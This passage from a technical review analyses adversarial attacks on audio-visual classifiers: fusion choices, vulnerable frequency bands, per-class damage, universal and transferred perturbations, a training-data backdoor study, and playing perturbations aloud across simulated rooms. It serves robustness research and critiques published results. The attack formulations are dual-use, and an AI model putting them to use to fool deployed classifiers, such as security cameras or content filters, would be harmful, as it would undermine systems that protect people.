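| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 43.0 | 15.7 |

Gradient modulation didn't make this classifier any less reliant on the sound, so we can't use its result under attack to judge what balancing the two streams would achieve. Gradient Blending did reduce that reliance, raising accuracy without the sound by 20 points, but accuracy under the sound attack rose by less than 5. Training the image encoder better evidently didn't make the sound encoder much less sensitive to a perturbation.

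### Checking the explanation against reported cases

On Kinetics-Sounds, Yang and colleagues' ordinary classifier relies mostly on the sound, and attacks on the sound do most of the damage. Reliance alone could explain that result, so cases where a classifier relies more on one stream but is more vulnerable to attacks on the other are more informative.

After CRMT training, the same classifier relies slightly more on the images but is still easier to attack through the sound. The two shares in the formula are about equal, so $r_a$ must be much smaller than $r_v$ in the units of that experiment.

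Tian and Xu's results are less clear-cut. On Kinetics-Sounds, their fused classifier probably relies more on the images, which are the better input on their own, but the sound-only classifier is easier to fool than the image-only one. The first effect would make the fused classifier more sensitive to attacks on the images, and the second to attacks on the sound, which may be why MIM does nearly equal damage through either stream.

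In the limiting case, a classifier ignores the sound completely, so $\eta_a$ is zero and the sound-only bound is infinite, however fragile the sound encoder is. The Kinetics-Sounds classifier that Li and colleagues attacked in 2022 comes close to this. A classifier that ignores the sound isn't more robust in any useful sense, because its predictions depend entirely on the images. Tian and Xu noticed that a defence can take this shortcut, and devised a score that penalises defended models for a bias towards one stream.

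Pretraining may affect how sensitive a stream is to small changes as well as how much the classifier relies on it. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, with three visual inputs: frames, optical flow and the difference between frames. When they trained it from scratch, gradient attacks on all three inputs lowered its accuracy from 44.9% to about 40%. When they started from ResNet18s pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 24.7%. If pretrained image encoders behave the same way in audio-visual classifiers, they would make the images easier to attack because the classifier would rely on the images more and because the encoders would respond more strongly to small changes. No published experiment separates these two effects.

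The theory fits all these cases, but only after the fact. The formula can be made to fit almost any ranking by choosing a share and a fragility for each stream. A proper test would measure both before the attack and use them to predict the result. Yang and colleagues came closest by estimating the indicators for pairs of classes on Kinetics-Sounds. The indicator was larger for the sound, as the attacks would suggest, and the imbalance varied between pairs. However, this is only one correct ranking, for a classifier in which the sound is both the preferred and the weaker stream. Estimating the indicators for classifiers whose images are the weaker stream would be more convincing.

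### Estimating the constants

Any such test needs values for the Lipschitz constants, which Yang and colleagues say take a lot of computation to determine. One approach is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. The product is an upper limit on $\tau$, but usually a very loose one. A network of 18 layers, each of which can at most double a change, has a limit of 262,144, although no real perturbation may be stretched nearly that much. Using that number in place of 3 would reduce the sound bound in the worked example from 0.84 to about 0.00001.

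A method that needs less computation is to take the gradient of the margin at the clip, or at several points nearby, and use the largest length. This can miss a steeper region. Suppose the sound margin falls at a rate of 3 for the first 0.2 units of perturbation and 6 after that. The attacker has to lower it by $3.8/1.5 = 2.53$, which takes a perturbation of only 0.52. Someone who measured the slope only at the clean clip would wrongly conclude that every perturbation below 0.84 is harmless. An estimated indicator may still rank the streams correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that perturbations below a given size are harmless.

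### Networks that mix the streams earlier

The derivation assumes that the sound margin depends only on the sound and the image margin only on the images. If the streams interact before the last layer, a change to the sound can also lower the image margin. Yang and colleagues extend the bound to this case with four Lipschitz constants in place of two. Writing $\tau_{va}$ for how fast the image margin can change with the sound, and $\tau_{aa}$ for how fast the sound margin can, the sound's indicator becomes

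$$\eta_a = c_a\tau_{aa} + c_v\tau_{va} .$$

In the worked example, setting $\tau_{va}$ to 1 raises the sound's indicator from 4.5 to 5.3 and lowers its bound from 0.84 to 0.72. The network that Tian and Xu trained to locate sound sources works this way.

The extended bound still holds, but reliance is harder to define. When a perturbed sound can change the image margin, $m_v$ no longer measures what the images contribute, and a small $m_a$ no longer means that the classifier can do without the sound. Yang and colleagues applied only the first step of their two-step training method to the transformer they attacked on VGGSound, because the second step assumes that the streams stay separate.

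## How do the fusion method, the audio network and the kind of sound change the damage?

If the streams interact before the last layer, perturbing the sound can lower the image margin as well as the sound margin, so a sound-only attack should do more damage the earlier the streams join. Li and colleagues (ICASSP 2021) tested this on AudioSet using a universal perturbation of the sound with a Euclidean norm of at most 0.3.

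### The point where the streams join

| Fusion | Clean mAP | mAP, sound attacked | Share of mAP lost | Clean AUC | AUC, sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 0.41 | 0.07 | 83% | 0.920 | 0.811 |
| middle, first version | 0.41 | 0.19 | 54% | 0.931 | 0.832 |
| middle, second version | 0.44 | 0.21 | 52% | 0.970 | 0.865 |
| late | 0.44 | 0.27 | 39% | 0.969 | 0.910 |

The two middle versions presumably join the streams before and after the transformer blocks. Li and colleagues conclude that the classifier is more robust when the streams join deeper in the network. The mAP results support this, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) shows an advantage only for late fusion. AUC falls by 0.059 with late fusion and by 0.099 to 0.109 with the other three versions, so early fusion does about as well as middle fusion by this measure. mAP depends heavily on the clips ranked highest for each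 class, and the attack on early fusion evidently does most of its extra damage there.

The four classifiers also differ in ways other than where they join the sound and images. Late fusion has the most parameters, as Li and colleagues point out, and its visual branch has two transformer layers and a pooling layer of its own. In early fusion, the visual features pass through audio layers instead, and the classifier may learn less from them. On clean clips, a sound-only network scores 0.392, early fusion scores only 0.02 higher, and late fusion scores 0.05 higher.

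Comparing late fusion with the second middle-fusion version avoids part of this problem, since both score 0.44 on clean clips. Under attack, late fusion scores 0.27 and middle fusion 0.21. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the joining point matters, though the two versions still differ in their number of parameters. A cleaner test would give every version the same number.

Late fusion doesn't always protect the prediction. The EPIC-Kitchens system that averages the scores of three separately trained classifiers also uses late fusion, but attacking any one input reduced its verb accuracy to at most 0.4%. However, that attack fitted a new perturbation to each clip, which makes it much stronger than the universal perturbation used on AudioSet.

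*Look, Listen, and Attack* (2023) tested a different kind of attack, the backdoor, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained classifier gives a chosen label whenever a trigger is present. The audio triggers were a sine tone and a high-frequency signal. When only one stream contained a trigger, the attack still succeeded often under early fusion, but much less often under late fusion. The paper suggests that a company could outsource the training of its most expensive stream, train the others itself and use late fusion as a defence.

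*Look, Listen, and Attack* uses "early fusion" to mean a classifier trained on concatenated features, which is how the cello classifier works. Its late fusion adds up scores, as the EPIC-Kitchens system does, yet a single-stream gradient attack on the EPIC-Kitchens system nearly always worked. The results probably differ because a backdoored network is trained to give the target label a score of ordinary size, which clean streams can outweigh, while a gradient attack keeps raising the wrong label's score as long as the budget allows.

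### Five fusion functions

Tian and Xu always combined the two feature vectors after both encoders and changed only the function that combines them. They tried sum, concatenation, FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) and two kinds of gating.

FiLM uses the sound features to rescale and shift the image features:

$$f_{av} = \alpha(f_a)\cdot f_v + f_a ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned layer of weights and the dot multiplies entry by entry. Gating multiplies each stream's features by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the other stream:

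$$f_1 = \sigma(f_a)\cdot f_v, \qquad f_2 = \sigma(f_v)\cdot f_a, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

*Gated sum* then adds $f_1$ and $f_2$, and *gated concatenation* joins them end to end. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 104 MIT-MUSIC test videos under FGSM.

| Fusion function | Clean | Sound attacked | Images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 |
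| FiLM | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 |
| gated sum | 89.42 | 33.65 | 44.23 | 4.81 |
| concatenation | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| gated concatenation | 89.42 | 45.19 | 43.27 | 13.46 |

The sound-only attack does more damage with sum, FiLM and gated sum fusion, while the image-only attack does more with the two kinds of concatenation. The dataset, encoders and attack are the same throughout, so the fusion function alone can apparently determine which stream is more vulnerable.

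But the gaps are small, ranging from 2 videos for gated concatenation to 11 for FiLM and gated sum. If the two attacks succeeded on unrelated videos, chance would typically produce a gap of about 7 even if they were equally damaging. With all three functions that add features, the sound attack succeeds on 10 or 11 more videos than the image attack, but these results come from the same test videos, so they aren't independent confirmations.

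The choice of fusion function mainly affects how much damage the sound-only attack does. Depending on the function, the number of videos classified correctly ranges from 30 to 54 under that attack, but only from 41 to 47 under the image-only attack.

FiLM has the lowest accuracy under the sound attack, which may be because it uses the sound to scale and shift the image features. Suppose an image feature is 2, and the clean sound gives a scale of 1.5 and a shift of 1. The fused feature is $1.5\cdot 2 + 1 = 4$. If the attack changes the scale to −0.5 and the shift to 0.5, the fused feature becomes $-0.5\cdot 2 + 0.5 = -0.5$. The image feature is still 2, but because the scale is now negative, a larger image feature would lower the fused feature instead of raising it.

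The gates give an attacker much less control. The encoders' features are never negative and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so every gate lies between 0.5 and 1. Through the gate, an attack on the sound can at most halve or double an image feature, and can't set it to zero or reverse its sign. This may be why gated sum behaves almost exactly like sum.

The difference between sum and concatenation is harder to explain. A sum is the special case of concatenation in which both streams have the same final weights, so any advantage of concatenation must come from how training sets the separate weights. Tian and Xu's sound network is fragile, since FGSM reduces the sound-only classifier to 0% accuracy. Training can give a fragile stream smaller weights under concatenation, but under a sum it would have to shrink the sound features themselves, which is possible but perhaps less likely. Measuring the weights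 and feature sizes in both classifiers would test this explanation.

Under the joint attack, classifiers using the two kinds of concatenation still classify 14 or 16 videos correctly, compared with 4 or 5 for the other fusion functions. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the streams inside the fusion function weakens the classifier. But gated concatenation, which multiplies one stream by the other, is more robust than a plain sum, which does not. Both kinds of concatenation keep a separate set of entries for each stream.

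Even that advantage may depend on FGSM being a weak attack. Joint MIM at the same budget reduces the concatenating classifier's accuracy to 0.00%. Tian and Xu report no MIM results for the other fusion functions, so their evidence for the reversal between sum and concatenation also comes only from FGSM, a one-step attack. Zhang and colleagues later combined both sum and concatenation with AlexNet and ResNet encoders, but they did so to study how attacks transfer between models.

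### Frequency bands and halves of a clip

Li and colleagues tested which parts of the sound are most vulnerable by attacking a sound-only network with perturbations limited to part of the spectrogram. The network scores 0.392 mAP on clean clips.

| Part the attack may change | mAP at a budget of 0.1 | mAP at a budget of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| whole spectrogram | 0.262 | 0.104 |
| lowest 20 mel bins | 0.192 | 0.077 |
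| middle 20 mel bins | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| highest 24 mel bins | 0.266 | 0.121 |
| first half of the clip | 0.274 | 0.171 |
| second half of the clip | 0.272 | 0.169 |

The paper doesn't give the frequencies of the bins. If they span 0 to 8,000 Hz, the lowest 20 reach about 800 Hz and the next 20 reach about 2,600 Hz. The lowest band would then contain the fundamental frequency of every open cello string.

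Perturbing the low bins does the most damage at both budgets, even though the high band has four more bins. Li and colleagues infer that the network gets more of its accuracy from low frequencies and that the features there are fragile. As with attacks on one stream, though, the damage could come from reliance, fragility or both. Blanking out each band in clean clips would show how much the network relies on it.

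They also use the result to partly explain why SpecAugment works. This training method for speech recognition hides frequency bands and stretches of time, and they argue that hiding fragile bands forces a network to learn more robust features. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by attacking networks trained with and without such masking.

The results for the two halves of the clip agree to within 0.002, as one would expect of excerpts from YouTube videos, where an event is about as likely to occur early as late. This agreement also suggests that the much larger differences between frequency bands aren't noise.

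The half-clip attacks leave five seconds of clean sound. They remove about 77% as much mAP as the whole-clip attack at a budget of 0.3, and over 90% as much at 0.1. If the loss were linear and the gradient equally strong in both halves, the figure would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, at either budget. The whole-clip attack at 0.1 therefore does less damage than the half-clip results would suggest.

### An attack that missed stronger perturbations

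The frequency results are stranger. At budgets of both 0.1 and 0.3, attacks restricted to the lowest 20 bins or to the middle band do more damage than the unrestricted attack, which could have used the same perturbations.

One possible cause is the number of steps. At a budget of 0.1, the attack takes only ten steps of 0.01, so the perturbation reaches a length of 0.1 only if all the steps point in the same direction. If the search changes direction, it leaves some of the budget unused. If successive steps were completely unrelated, the perturbation would typically have a length of only 0.03. The projection in PGD has no effect, because ten steps of this size can't exceed the budget.

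Confining the attack to one band may keep its steps better aligned, because the search has fewer directions to move in. That would explain why the restricted attacks did better, but the paper doesn't report the final lengths of the perturbations. Running the attack for several times as many steps would be an easy check.

The attack's objective may also contribute. PGD raises the loss, but the results are reported in mAP, which depends only on how clips rank against one another. The unrestricted attack could therefore have raised the loss more and still disturbed the rankings less. In either case, the mAP figures under attack are probably too high.

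This also affects the comparison of fusion methods, because those tests used an unrestricted attack at 0.3. The attacked values of 0.07 to 0.27 are upper limits on the classifiers' performance under the best attack. A stronger search might lower all of them equally or reveal weaknesses in late fusion that the short search missed.

### Convolutional, recurrent and self-attention networks

Li and colleagues also compared three audio networks under a perturbation with a Euclidean budget of 0.3. ResNet uses only convolutions, with shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. The convolutional recurrent network (CRNN) adds a recurrent layer, which processes the time steps in order. The convolutional self-attention network (CSN) replaces the recurrent layer with transformer blocks. The figures are averages over three training runs.

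| Network | Inputs | Clean mAP | mAP, sound attacked | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | sound | 0.352 | 0.214 | 39% |
| CRNN | sound | 0.356 | 0.183 | 49% |
| CSN | sound | 0.392 | 0.221 | 44% |
| CSN with late fusion | sound and images | 0.441 | 0.271 | 39% |

Self-attention gives the best accuracy among the sound-only networks, but ResNet loses the least under attack. Li and colleagues conclude that convolutional layers are more robust. One network is weak evidence for this, especially as the other two also consist largely of convolutions. The attacked scores of ResNet and CSN are only 0.007 apart, and the paper doesn't report how much the three runs varied.

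They conjecture that ResNet's shortcuts obscure the gradient. A network with obscured gradients can look robust because gradient-based attacks miss damaging perturbations that exist nearby. This explanation is doubtful, because the transformer blocks in CSN also have shortcuts, and shortcuts normally help gradients pass through a network. Attacking ResNet with perturbations computed on CSN, or with a search that uses no gradients, would show whether its robustness is real.

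The figure for CSN has a more serious problem. In the frequency experiment, an unrestricted attack with the same norm and budget left the sound-only CSN with an mAP of 0.104, less than half the 0.221 in this comparison. The AUC is almost the same in both experiments (0.865 and 0.872), so the attacks may have been about equally strong and one of the mAP figures may be wrong. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

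The meaning of the fusion results depends on which figure is right. If it is 0.104, CSN loses 73% of its mAP and is the least robust of the three audio networks. Late fusion's mAP of 0.27 would then be 0.17 higher than that of sound alone, a much larger gap than on clean clips, so the clean images would clearly be preventing many errors.

If the right figure is 0.221, late fusion is ahead of the sound-only network by 0.05 with or without the attack, so the images help as much as usual but give no extra protection. Under attack, both middle-fusion classifiers would do slightly worse than the sound-only network, and early fusion would do far worse. Late fusion is the most robust of the four whichever figure is right.

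### Which sounds survive

A perturbation with a budget of 0.1 harms some classes far more than others. The table gives the average precision of the sound-only CSN for selected classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Class | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| speech | 76.5 | 60.5 |
| smoke detector | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| music | 80.5 | 54.7 |
| emergency vehicle | 86.9 | 50.6 |
| sine wave | 42.2 | 41.6 |
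| siren | 84.9 | 41.6 |
| bagpipes | 84.8 | 26.0 |
| crowing | 86.3 | 19.6 |
| civil defence siren | 85.1 | 4.3 |
| sizzle | 71.4 | 2.2 |
| mains hum | 24.1 | 0.4 |
| change ringing | 86.5 | 0.2 |

Change ringing (ringing church bells in a continually changing order) is the network's second-best class on clean clips. Under attack, its average precision falls to about what random ranking would give for a class with 40 clips in a test set of 20,000.

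To cause this collapse, the perturbation, which is the same for every clip, must lower the change-ringing scores of clips with bells relative to those of clips without them. If it lowered every clip's score by the same amount, the ranking and the average precision would stay the same.

Li and colleagues note that speech and music, the classes with the most training clips in AudioSet, lose relatively little performance under attack. Average precision may explain part of this, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of clips that contain the class. If a quarter of the test clips contained music, the average precision for music would stay near 25% even with a random ranking, while that for a rare class could fall almost to zero.

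The number of training clips also can't explain the results for the smoke detector or the sine wave, which are unlikely to be among the most common labels. For the sine wave, Li and colleagues suggest that sounds with a well-defined structure resist the attack. But mains hum, the steady low tone of electrical equipment, is about as simple as a sound can be, and its average precision collapses. Results also vary among sirens, with the emergency-vehicle class keeping more than half of its average precision and the civil defence siren keeping a twentieth.

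They also observe that performance tends to drop a lot on classes with high-frequency sounds. This is consistent with the finding that low-frequency perturbations are the most damaging, because added energy in the low bins could make the classifier mistake a sizzling pan for an engine even if the high frequencies that identify the sizzle are unchanged.

The class results provide little support for the claim that CSN is more robust overall than CRNN. Of the eight classes that Li and colleagues list, CSN scores higher under attack on four, CRNN scores higher on three, and they tie on mains hum. For mosquitoes, CSN falls from 61.2 to 11.4 and CRNN from 54.1 to 6.2, but for whale calls, CSN falls from 33.9 to 0.5 and CRNN from 45.4 to 1.8. Li and colleagues picked these eight because the networks differed on them, so they aren't a fair sample of the 527 classes.

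All these class results come from sound-only networks. A fused classifier might still recognize some of the collapsed classes from clean images, for example when the bells are in view, but no published table gives a fused classifier's losses by class under a sound-only attack.

### The density and convexity of a class

In 2022, Li and colleagues proposed two measures that estimate a class's robustness without running an attack. Both use the *bottleneck features* of the class's clips, the vector that an encoder produces for each clip.

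The first measure is *density*. The centre of a class is the average of its clips' feature vectors. Let $R_c$ be the distance from the centre of class $c$ to its farthest clip, and $R_{c,\tau}$ the distance within which a share $\tau$ of its clips lie. With $n_c$ clips in the class, the density is

$$\rho_c = \frac{n_c - \tau n_c}{\log V(R_c) - \log V(R_{c,\tau})}, \qquad V(R) = \frac{\big(2\,\Gamma(\tfrac{1}{p}+1)\,R\big)^d}{\Gamma(\tfrac{d}{p}+1)} .$$

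$V(R)$ is the volume of a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions under the $\ell_p$ norm, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The numerator is the number of clips in the outer shell, which Li and colleagues call the "crust" in their slides. They reason that a dense crust makes the clips inside it more robust.

The formula is simpler than it looks. The gamma functions appear in both volumes and cancel, which leaves

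$$\rho_c = \frac{(1-\tau)\,n_c}{d\,\log(R_c/R_{c,\tau})} .$$

If a class has 1,000 clips with 512 features each, 80% of them lie within a distance of 10 from the centre, and the farthest is at 12, the density is $200/(512\cdot 0.182)$, or about 2.1. With 10,000 clips distributed the same way, it is 21. The density therefore rises in proportion to the size of the class, and on a dataset as unbalanced as AudioSet it may largely measure how common a class is. It is also sensitive to a single unusual clip, since moving the farthest one from 12 to 20 in the 1,000-clip class lowers the density from 2.1 to 0.6.

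The second measure, *convexity*, tests whether blends of two clips from a class still get the label of that class. It picks two clips, blends their features as $\hat{x} = \theta x_1 + (1-\theta)x_2$ with a random $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and runs the rest of the network on the result. Over $n$ blends,

$$\kappa_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}_i) = y_c\} ,$$

which is the share of blends that get the label $y_c$. Li and colleagues use 2,000 blends per class. A value of 0.9 means that 1,800 of them keep the label.

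$\kappa_c$ can be low for two reasons. The class's region of feature space may have an irregular shape, so that a straight line between two correctly classified clips passes through another class's region, or the classifier may already get many clean clips of the class wrong. If only a linear layer followed the features, as in the cello classifier, every blend of two correctly classified clips of the same class would keep its label, so $\kappa_c$ would depend only on errors at the endpoints.

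Li and colleagues plotted the convexity and density of AudioSet's sound classes against the *performance drop rate*, the share of a class's clean performance that the attack removes. Classes with higher convexity tended to lose less, as did classes with higher density. Some dense classes lost little despite low convexity. Li and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, so it is unclear how well either measure predicts the loss for a single class. They also don't separate the effect of density from that of class size, although the earlier results on speech and music linked the amount of training data to robustness.

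By these measures, fused classifiers are more robust than single-stream ones for only a limited number of classes. Li and colleagues also use the measures to choose which clips to blend in mix-up training.

In one paper, sounds with simple waveforms, such as sirens, bells and children crying, survive better than complex ones such as traffic and machinery. But in the 2020 experiment, with the same norm and budget, change ringing and the civil defence siren were among the worst-hit classes. The two papers used different attack settings and may have used different audio networks, so a class's robustness seems to depend on the model and the attack as much as on the sound.

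Both measures also leave out how fast the features change with the input. Two encoders that produce the same features for every clean clip would have the same density and convexity, even if one were far easier to attack.

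## What can an attacker do without access to the model?

In most experiments on fused classifiers, the attacker has the weights, the clip and its correct label, and can alter the digital input just before classification. Few real attackers would have all of these advantages. Someone who uploads a video to a platform controls the file but doesn't have the weights of the platform's classifier. Someone with a loudspeaker near a home-security camera has neither the weights nor control of the file, and doesn't know what else the microphone will pick up.

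An attacker who doesn't know which clip will be classified can use a universal perturbation, which is designed to work on many clips. Without the model's weights, the attacker can compute a perturbation on a different model and transfer it to the target. An attacker who can't edit the file can play the perturbation aloud, but the room and the equipment then distort it before it reaches the classifier.

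### One perturbation for many clips

In 2020, Li and colleagues looked for the single sound perturbation that most raises the average loss over AudioSet's training clips:

$$\max_{\|\delta_a\|_2\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_a,x_v,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x_a+\delta_a,\,x_v),\,y)\big].$$

The maximum is outside the average, so every clip gets the same $\delta_a$. An attacker could prepare this perturbation in advance and add it to clips whose content and labels they don't know, but they would still need the model's weights to compute it.

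Li and colleagues' 2022 formula puts the maximum inside the average, so it describes a separate perturbation for each clip rather than a universal one. Their theorem about breakable clips also concerns a "sample-wise" attack. But the formula appears under the heading "Universal Adversarial Perturbations", and elsewhere they attribute the measured loss of accuracy to a universal perturbation. They cite the formula from a well-known paper on adversarial training, where the maximum does belong inside the average, so they may have copied it without adapting it. It is unclear from the wording alone which attack they ran.

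The results are more consistent with a universal perturbation than with one fitted to each clip. Suppose a fixed perturbation adds 5 points to the "tap dancing" score of every clip. Nearly every clip then gets the label "tap dancing", and accuracy falls to about 3% with 34 classes. But the order of the clips by their "chopping wood" score stays the same, so mAP hardly changes. The image-only attack on Kinetics-Sounds had a milder effect of this kind. Accuracy fell to 6.6%, but a clip from a given class still scored higher for that class than a clip from outside it 85% of the time. A perturbation fitted to each clip specifically lowers the true label's score, which should disturb the order more, although a weak one that only just changes the label might not.

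The AudioSet results also suggest that the 2022 attack did not fit a new perturbation to every clip. At a budget of 0.1, it left a sound-only classifier with an mAP of 0.183. In 2020, a universal perturbation of the lowest 20 frequency bins, with the same budget and half as many steps, left a similar classifier with 0.192. The difference would probably have been much larger if the later attack had fitted a perturbation to each clip.

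The ranking of the streams on Kinetics-Sounds, where the sound-only attack lowered accuracy by less than one point, depends on whether each clip had its own perturbation or all clips shared one. If each clip had its own, the result is good evidence that the classifier hardly used the sound. If all clips shared one, the result shows only that the search found no fixed sound that works on most clips, and a perturbation fitted to each clip might lower accuracy far more. A shared perturbation would also make the image result more alarming, because an attacker could compute one pattern and add it to any video.

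Universal perturbations also work on classifiers that take the waveform as input. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways to compute them for sound-only networks. A greedy method from computer vision accumulates small changes that push inputs towards the decision boundary. The paper's own method minimises one objective over a batch of clips, and is more successful than the greedy method when the attacker has few clips to train on. Its success rates were above 85.0% for targeted attacks and 83.1% for untargeted ones.

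The targeted attack's higher success rate is unexpected. A perturbation that turns every clip into "siren" also makes the label wrong for every clip that isn't a siren, so an untargeted attack should succeed about as often or more. Either the untargeted search missed some good perturbations, or the two figures come from different networks. The networks are one-dimensional and convolutional, like Tian and Xu's audio network, but they don't also receive clean images that could counteract the perturbed sound.

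A fixed perturbation may also depend on timing. The one from 2020 covers all of a ten-second spectrogram. A camera that classifies live sound cuts the stream into windows at moments the attacker doesn't know. If the attacker plays the perturbation in a loop and a window starts three seconds late, the classifier receives the last seven seconds of the pattern followed by the first three. An attacker can prepare for this by averaging the loss over random shifts during the search, but a perturbation that has to work at every shift can't be stronger than the best one for a known starting time.

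### Attacking a substitute model

An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on a substitute, or *surrogate*, model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Kinetics-Sounds dataset with eight fused classifiers, one for each combination of two visual networks, two audio networks and two fusion functions (sum and concatenation). The researchers perturbed both the sound and the images, so these results don't show which is easier to attack.

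Plain FGSM had a success rate of 78.3% on the surrogate and an average of 31.7% on the other seven models. The 31.7% may include clips that the models would have misclassified without an attack. Tian and Xu's classifier misclassifies 27.6% of clean Kinetics-Sounds clips. If the seven models are about as accurate and their ordinary errors are included, the transferred perturbation adds only about four percentage points.

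Zhang and colleagues increased this figure by computing the gradient on several copies of the clip, each with random moments masked. Masking the sound raised it by up to 3.8 points, masking the images by up to 9.3, and masking both by up to 13.8. A gradient from a single copy may depend on a detail of one moment that affects only the surrogate. Averaging over masked copies favours changes that still work when that moment is missing, which are more likely to work on another network. Masking too much of the clip weakens the attack because the copies no longer contain enough information.

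In an ablation, iterative FGSM's success rate on other models fell as the number of steps grew, because the perturbation became too specific to the surrogate. Adding momentum helped in some cases, but with one surrogate that used sum fusion, it lowered the success rate to 2.3 points below FGSM's 31.5%. So the strongest attack on a known model may not be the best one against an unknown model.

### Temporal invariance and misalignment

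Zhang and colleagues designed two additions to the loss to help perturbations transfer. The *temporal invariance* term favours perturbations that affect features lasting the whole clip. At each time step $t$, it averages the sound features into one number, $\bar f_a(t)$, and the image features into another, $\bar f_v(t)$. The attack keeps the variance of both over time small:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathrm{Var}_t\big[\bar f_a(t)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_t\big[\bar f_v(t)\big].$$

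If the averages for the sound at four moments of the cello clip are 2, 4, 3 and 3, their variance is 0.5. If they are all 3, it is zero. The idea is that different networks probably all use the cello's steady timbre and its shape in the frame, while a brief scrape of the bow may affect only one of them. The measure is crude because if one feature rises from 1 to 5 while another falls from 5 to 1, their average stays the same. The attack also masks, blurs, rescales and blends the inputs, so the variance term may account for only part of its success.

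The *misalignment* term pushes the features of the two streams apart. On a clean clip, the sound and the image both indicate a cello, and this agreement may help the classifier resist a perturbation. The attack lowers the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors,

$$\mathcal{L}_M = \frac{f_a\cdot f_v}{\|f_a\|_2\,\|f_v\|_2},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. (The published formula has the length of the product $f_a\cdot f_v$ in the denominator. That would always give 1 or −1, so it must be a misprint.)

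The evidence for this idea is that, among four existing attacks, those that transferred better also left the sound and image feature vectors less similar. But a more effective attack probably changes the features more in every respect, so the lower similarity could be a side effect. It is also unclear what the similarity means in a classifier that concatenates the features, because the seventh sound feature and the seventh image feature, for example, have separate weights and need not represent anything related. With sum fusion they share weights, so comparing them makes more sense.

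The full attack maximises

$$\mathcal{L} - \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_M ,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two terms. It achieved an average success rate of 95.2% on the eight models. This average includes the surrogate, but that makes little difference. If the attack always succeeded on the surrogate, the average for the other seven would still be 94.5%. On the same eight-model basis, the first FGSM experiment comes to 37.5%.

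On MIT-MUSIC, the full attack reached 97.1%, compared with 85.1% for the best existing attack. The misalignment attack alone reached 93.7%, which is better evidence for the idea than the correlation across four attacks. This version of the dataset includes duets and has about 137 test videos.

Zhang and colleagues don't give a perturbation budget, which makes their high success rates hard to interpret. Noise loud enough to drown out the cello, together with equally strong noise in the frames, would defeat almost any classifier, even if the attacker had no surrogate. The comparison with other attacks is still informative if they all used the same budget, but we can't tell from the 95.2% success rate whether a viewer would notice the perturbation.

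The attacker in these experiments also knows a lot about the target. All eight models learned the same classes from the same dataset. Each model has three components, with two options for each, so only one of the seven other models shares no component with the surrogate. Another has the same two encoders and differs only in its fusion function, which joins the features. Zhang and colleagues note that perturbations on MIT-MUSIC transferred more easily between similar models, and they give the example of a pair that differs only in the fusion function.

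In another experiment, they computed each perturbation on seven models together and tested it on the eighth. All of their own attacks then succeeded on every clip. But the seven models always included one with the same encoders as the eighth. A platform's classifier, which may have a different architecture, training set and list of labels, would be a harder test.

### Why concatenation resisted better

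Zhang and colleagues found that models with concatenated features were harder to fool than models with summed features, but they don't explain why. Tian and Xu also found that concatenation held up better than summing against a joint FGSM attack with full access to the model. The resistance may therefore have little to do with transfer. Models that concatenate features may tolerate larger changes from any source, perhaps because each stream has its own weights.

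A difference in clean accuracy could also produce this result, because the success rate may include clips that the models mislabel even without an attack. Counting only clips that both kinds of model label correctly before the attack would rule this out. Either way, the advantage gives little protection against an attacker with several surrogates. When FGSM used seven models at once, its average success rate against the concatenating models reached 79.9%.

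### Partial access and repeated attempts

Some attackers know part of the system, because many classifiers start from encoders that anyone can download. Such an attacker may have a close copy of the audio network without the fusion layers. In a similar case, the EPIC-Kitchens attack computed on a single-stream classifier did nearly as much damage as the attack with full access. This suggests that hiding the fusion layers gives little protection if the attacker has a similar encoder. The result is better evidence on single-stream attacks than the joint transfer experiments, because only one input changed.

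An attacker can also learn something about the classifier by uploading different versions of a video and seeing which ones the platform blocks. With enough attempts, an algorithm can use these responses to search for a perturbation without any gradient. However, each attempt reveals very little when the only response is "blocked" or "accepted", and a platform can limit the number of uploads. The transfer attacks above don't need these responses.

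### Playing the perturbation aloud

In principle, an attacker can easily alter the sound alone by playing audio through a loudspeaker outside the camera's view. Altering only the images in a real room would require changing the lighting, an object in the scene or the lens. This advantage of attacking the sound does not depend on which stream is more sensitive to a perturbation of a given norm.

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) names reverberation and noise from the loudspeaker and the microphone as the main obstacles to playing an attack through a loudspeaker. If an echo arrives 10 milliseconds after the direct sound, it strengthens a tone at 1,000 Hz, which completes exactly ten cycles in that time, but partly cancels one at 1,050 Hz, which completes ten and a half. The echo therefore changes the relative strengths of neighbouring frequencies in a carefully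 computed perturbation, and moving the loudspeaker changes them again.

A common remedy is to include many possible rooms in the search. Let $h$ be a room's *impulse response*, the sound that a microphone records when the loudspeaker plays a single click. It contains the direct sound and all the echoes. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\delta_a}\; \mathbb{E}_{h,n}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x_a + h * \delta_a + n,\; x_v),\, y)\big],$$

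where $n$ is background noise and $*$ is convolution, which replaces each sample of the perturbation with a scaled copy of $h$ and adds up the copies. Averaging over many $h$ and $n$ favours a perturbation that works in most rooms over one that depends on a particular echo. For a live recording, the attacker would also have to average over clips and starting times, since the sound $x_a$ hasn't happened yet.

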